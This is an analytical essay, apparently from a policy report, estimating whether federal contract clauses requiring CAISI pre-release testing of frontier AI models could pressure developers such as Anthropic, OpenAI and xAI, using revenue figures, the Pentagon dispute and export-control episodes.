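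Government contracts account for less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its prospectus, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). At the third-quarter revenue pace, 1% would be $680 million a year, so direct federal sales must be below that.

The company had described the same business differently in March, when it asked a court to block the Department of Defense's sanctions. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public customers in 2026 and several billion within five years. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, he also expected to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected defense contracts. The figures don't necessarily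 conflict. Public customers may include states and firms that resell to agencies, and half a billion dollars was a much larger share of Anthropic's revenue in March than in the autumn. The documents also served different purposes, since a company wants its losses to look large when it seeks an injunction but wants to show investors that it doesn't depend on a difficult customer when it sells shares.

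### What a 30-day delay costs

A 30-day delay to a new model would cost Anthropic far less than 30 days of revenue, which is about $5.5 billion. The company would keep selling its older models, and many customers who wanted the new one would buy it a month later. Some of the lost revenue would also have gone to running the new model. The delay would therefore cost the company the additional profit that the new model would have earned in those 30 days, plus any business that moved to a rival.

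The first part of that loss can be estimated as the number of days, times daily revenue, times the share that the new model would have added, times the profit on each additional dollar. The table uses Anthropic's daily revenue of $185 million. The other figures are invented, including the 50% profit on each additional dollar.

| Assumption | Calculation | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| The model was ready 30 days before the planned launch, and only the access version applies | No delay | $0 |
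| The new model would have added 2% to revenue | 30 × $185 million × 2% × 50% | $56 million |
| It would have added 10% | 30 × $185 million × 10% × 50% | $278 million |
| It would have added 10%, and 1% of all sales go to a rival for a year | $278 million + (365 × $185 million × 1% × 50%) | $615 million |
| It would have added 30% | 30 × $185 million × 30% × 50% | $833 million |

Anthropic's recent growth gives some idea of which rows are realistic. Its revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third. At that pace, revenue over the following 30 days would average nearly 7% above its starting level. New models cause only some of this growth, so 10% is a generous estimate for most launches, though a model far ahead of its rivals could exceed it.

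The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 provide one real case for comparison. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone on 12 June because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced their return on 1 July. Its best models were unavailable for almost the last three weeks of the second quarter. Even so, preliminary revenue for that quarter was more than $11.5 billion, at least 14 times the figure a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). This supports the view that older models sustain most of the revenue, but we can't tell from it how much more Anthropic would have earned without the suspension. Withdrawing a model is also worse for customers than launching it late, because they may already have built products on it.

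### How much delay a contract can buy

The same assumptions show how long a developer would delay a new model for the sake of its federal profits. Each day of delay costs $1.85 million in profit if the model would have added 2% to revenue, and $9.25 million if it would have added 10%.

| Federal business at stake | Yearly profit, at 50% | Delay it covers if the model adds 2% | Delay it covers if the model adds 10% |
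|---|---|---|---|
| The $2 million benefits chatbot | $1 million | 13 hours | Under 3 hours |
| One defense award, $100 million a year | $50 million | 27 days | 5 days |
| All public-sector sales, $500 million a year | $250 million | 135 days | 27 days |

The benefits agency has almost no leverage over a launch, even on the generous assumption that the developer gets the full $2 million and not just a fee from the software firm. A defense award could be worth a short delay to the developer. To get a delay of close to a month, the government would have to put all of the developer's public-sector business at stake, which would require a common clause across agencies. That kind of clause also raises the hardest questions under the Procurement Act.

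These figures assume one delayed launch a year. With four, each period would be a quarter as long, so in the last column a developer's entire public-sector profit would cover only about a week of delay per launch. Because the hold version has no time limit, a careful company would plan for a delay much longer than the average.

The access version is far cheaper. Suppose the developer assigns ten people to help CAISI for a month and spends $2 million, including computing. If the model is ready 30 days before launch, a defense award is worth 25 times that expense. If the developer normally launches 20 days after finishing a model, it has to wait another 10 days, which costs $18.5 million at 2% and $92.5 million at 10%. The developer could avoid some of that delay if the clause let it submit a nearly finished version, but CAISI would then be testing a model that might still change.

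### Customers who follow the government

Federal approval may help a developer win private customers, and the Anthropic dispute produced the best evidence of how those customers react when the government withdraws its approval. The Standard reports that the dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. Anthropic also lost more than $100 million in expected sales when a partner dropped Claude from its Food and Drug Administration work.

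Most of these customers had no legal reason to react. The designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of defense contracts, as Amodei emphasized on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. Four days later Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Rao was counting customers who feared a broader reading of the designation, including defense contractors. Anthropic might lose half or all of its revenue from those contractors.

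The damage can also spread to companies that build on a developer's model. Figma, which makes design software, used Claude for the AI features in products it sells to agencies. In May it warned investors that the designation might hurt its federal sales if it could not find a suitable replacement for Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

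But other customers moved toward Anthropic. The number of clients spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February and passed 1,000, according to Quartz. Claude downloads rose 51% the weekend OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, and removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day. These figures don't isolate the effect of the dispute, because some of the growth came from better models and the court order in March limited the damage. Still, they make it hard to assume that customers generally follow the government.

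Much probably depends on what the government asks for. Many consumers dislike surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a developer can gain business by refusing to support either. But few would switch chatbots to support a company that refused a safety test. C is therefore likely to favor accepting a testing condition, though perhaps only slightly.

### Fear of a larger loss

The government's influence over a large developer comes mostly from S. Suppose officials might respond to a company's refusal of a 30-day hold with steps that cost it $2 billion in revenue, a low reading of Rao's estimate, and that half of this is profit. The hold costs $278 million, and the defense award brings in $50 million a year. The company should then accept the hold if it thinks the chance that refusal leads to those steps is above 23%. For the access version, a chance of well under 1% would usually be enough,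 even without the award. The calculation is the same for an unlawful sanction, because customers may leave long before a court blocks it.

Companies preparing to sell shares have even more at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reported that investors were hoping for a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic, and predicted that OpenAI would go public the following year. If bad relations with the government lowered Anthropic's valuation by 0.5%, its shareholders would lose $10 billion, 50 times the ceiling of a defense award.

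In its prospectus, Anthropic lists the February ban, the designation and the June export controls, warns of possible "material revenue losses", and tells investors that similar restrictions could return, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). These warnings deserve more weight than most in such documents because the listed events had already happened, whereas companies usually include almost every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

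SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, depends on the government much more. In a filing, it described strong relationships with federal agencies as critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle. A dispute about Grok could therefore also put its government work on rocket launches and satellites at risk. Officials could not lawfully use a testing clause in an AI contract to punish the rocket business, but SpaceX's executives might still avoid a dispute because they couldn't be sure how officials would respond.

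### Other reasons to comply

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are in a similar position because of their cloud services. In December 2022 the Department of Defense chose them and Oracle for a cloud contract with a shared ceiling of $9 billion, 45 times the size of one AI award. With that much business at stake, the cloud companies might urge the developers whose models they sell to accept a test, even if those developers sell little to the government directly.

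Federal business is also valuable because it can give a company access to classified work. Clearances and approval for a secure network take a long time to obtain, and a company that loses them may have to start again while its rivals build on theirs. Classified work is also useful outside government, because a bank worried about data leaks can take some comfort in knowing that the military trusts a developer with its secrets.

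A company that takes part in a voluntary scheme can also help write the rules. Tillipman points out that the testing framework had no detailed terms when OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed Trump's order, and that the companies involved would help draft them. Industry pressure had already helped cut the access period from 90 days to 30. If that influence saved a developer even a few days on every future launch, it would be worth more than most federal contracts. Tillipman notes that no agency wants to have chosen the model that later causes a major cyber incident. A record of government testing helps the official who buys the model defend that choice if something goes wrong.

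All of these benefits are hard to put in dollars, which weakens the model because an analyst could always explain a company's decision after the fact by choosing a value for S or C that fits. The model is more useful for comparing the two versions of the clause. Under almost any reasonable assumptions, early access is cheap enough for an existing supplier to accept, but the supplier would accept an open-ended hold only under government-wide pressure or a serious threat.

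### Developers and models outside its reach

A contract term has no effect on a developer that doesn't want federal customers, either directly or through other firms, and officials have few ordinary ways to punish such a company. A young company with private funding, for example, could spend years on research before it sells anything. Its models may still be among the most capable.

Foreign developers are mostly in this group. A Chinese company that federal agencies refuse to buy from has no federal sales to lose, yet American hackers and businesses can still use its models. Semafor describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in a price war with Chinese competitors. If a hold delays only American suppliers, some customers will turn to those competitors in the meantime. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) after the June export controls said foreign customers might drift toward models from their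 own countries. A short test would probably not drive customers away, but repeated and unpredictable holds might.

Agencies can download an open-weight model without paying its developer, in which case the government has no payment to withhold. The government has more influence over a company like Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models and is one of the eight companies with access to classified networks. For a small company, one federal agreement can be a large share of its business and a signal to investors.

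The example clause also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Its 30 days count back from a commercial release, so a model that is never released has no deadline. An internal model can still be dangerous, since an employee might misuse it or an outsider might steal the weights, and it may help the company build its next model. The hold version would add a small reason to keep a model private for longer, because the company could use it immediately while customers waited. To cover internal models, the clause would have to count from another event, such as the end of training or the first use by employees. That would make compliance harder to check and tie the clause even less closely to the product the agency is buying.

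### The government needs its suppliers too

A buyer's threat to leave a supplier works only if the buyer has an alternative. A Department of Defense official told Vincent that the department is building its systems to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all available on GenAI.mil, so the department could drop one of them and its staff would still have the other two.

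The eight companies on the classified networks are not all interchangeable, because several mainly supply chips or cloud computing. If three or four leading developers all refused a clause, the department would be left without a frontier model. Coordinating a refusal could violate antitrust law, but each developer might decide on its own that an open-ended hold would cost more than the contract is worth.

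The government also has less leverage when one model is clearly the best at something officials need. In April 2026, less than two months after ordering agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, President Trump told CNBC that the company was "shaping up" and could be very useful, according to GovWin IQ. GovWin IQ attributes the renewed interest largely to the hacking abilities of the company's Mythos model.

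### Competing demands for the same leverage

A developer compares the total cost of a contract's conditions with the total value of the business, so each condition reduces the amount it would be willing to spend on meeting others. Suppose a defense award brings in $50 million in profit a year. If the department's terms on military use cost the developer $30 million in lost customers and staff, and tests for political bias cost another $10 million, only $10 million remains to pay for a testing requirement. At $9.25 million a day, that would cover a testing delay of about one day.

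The government has used much of its influence for aims other than testing, including unrestricted military use, political neutrality, prices close to zero and better terms for federal data. Officials might reasonably consider some of these aims more urgent than testing an unreleased model, but a developer that has just agreed to them will be less willing to delay a launch for testing.

Developers can also win back some of what they give up. In March 2026, days after making their deal, OpenAI and the department responded to a public backlash by agreeing to add protections against domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

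*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the department asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates"; OpenAI says it rejected that wording. Meeting such a request would mean weakening the safeguards that CAISI would test. But CAISI also needs a version that rarely refuses so it can measure a model's underlying abilities. If a developer had already built one for the military, giving CAISI a copy before release would take little extra work.
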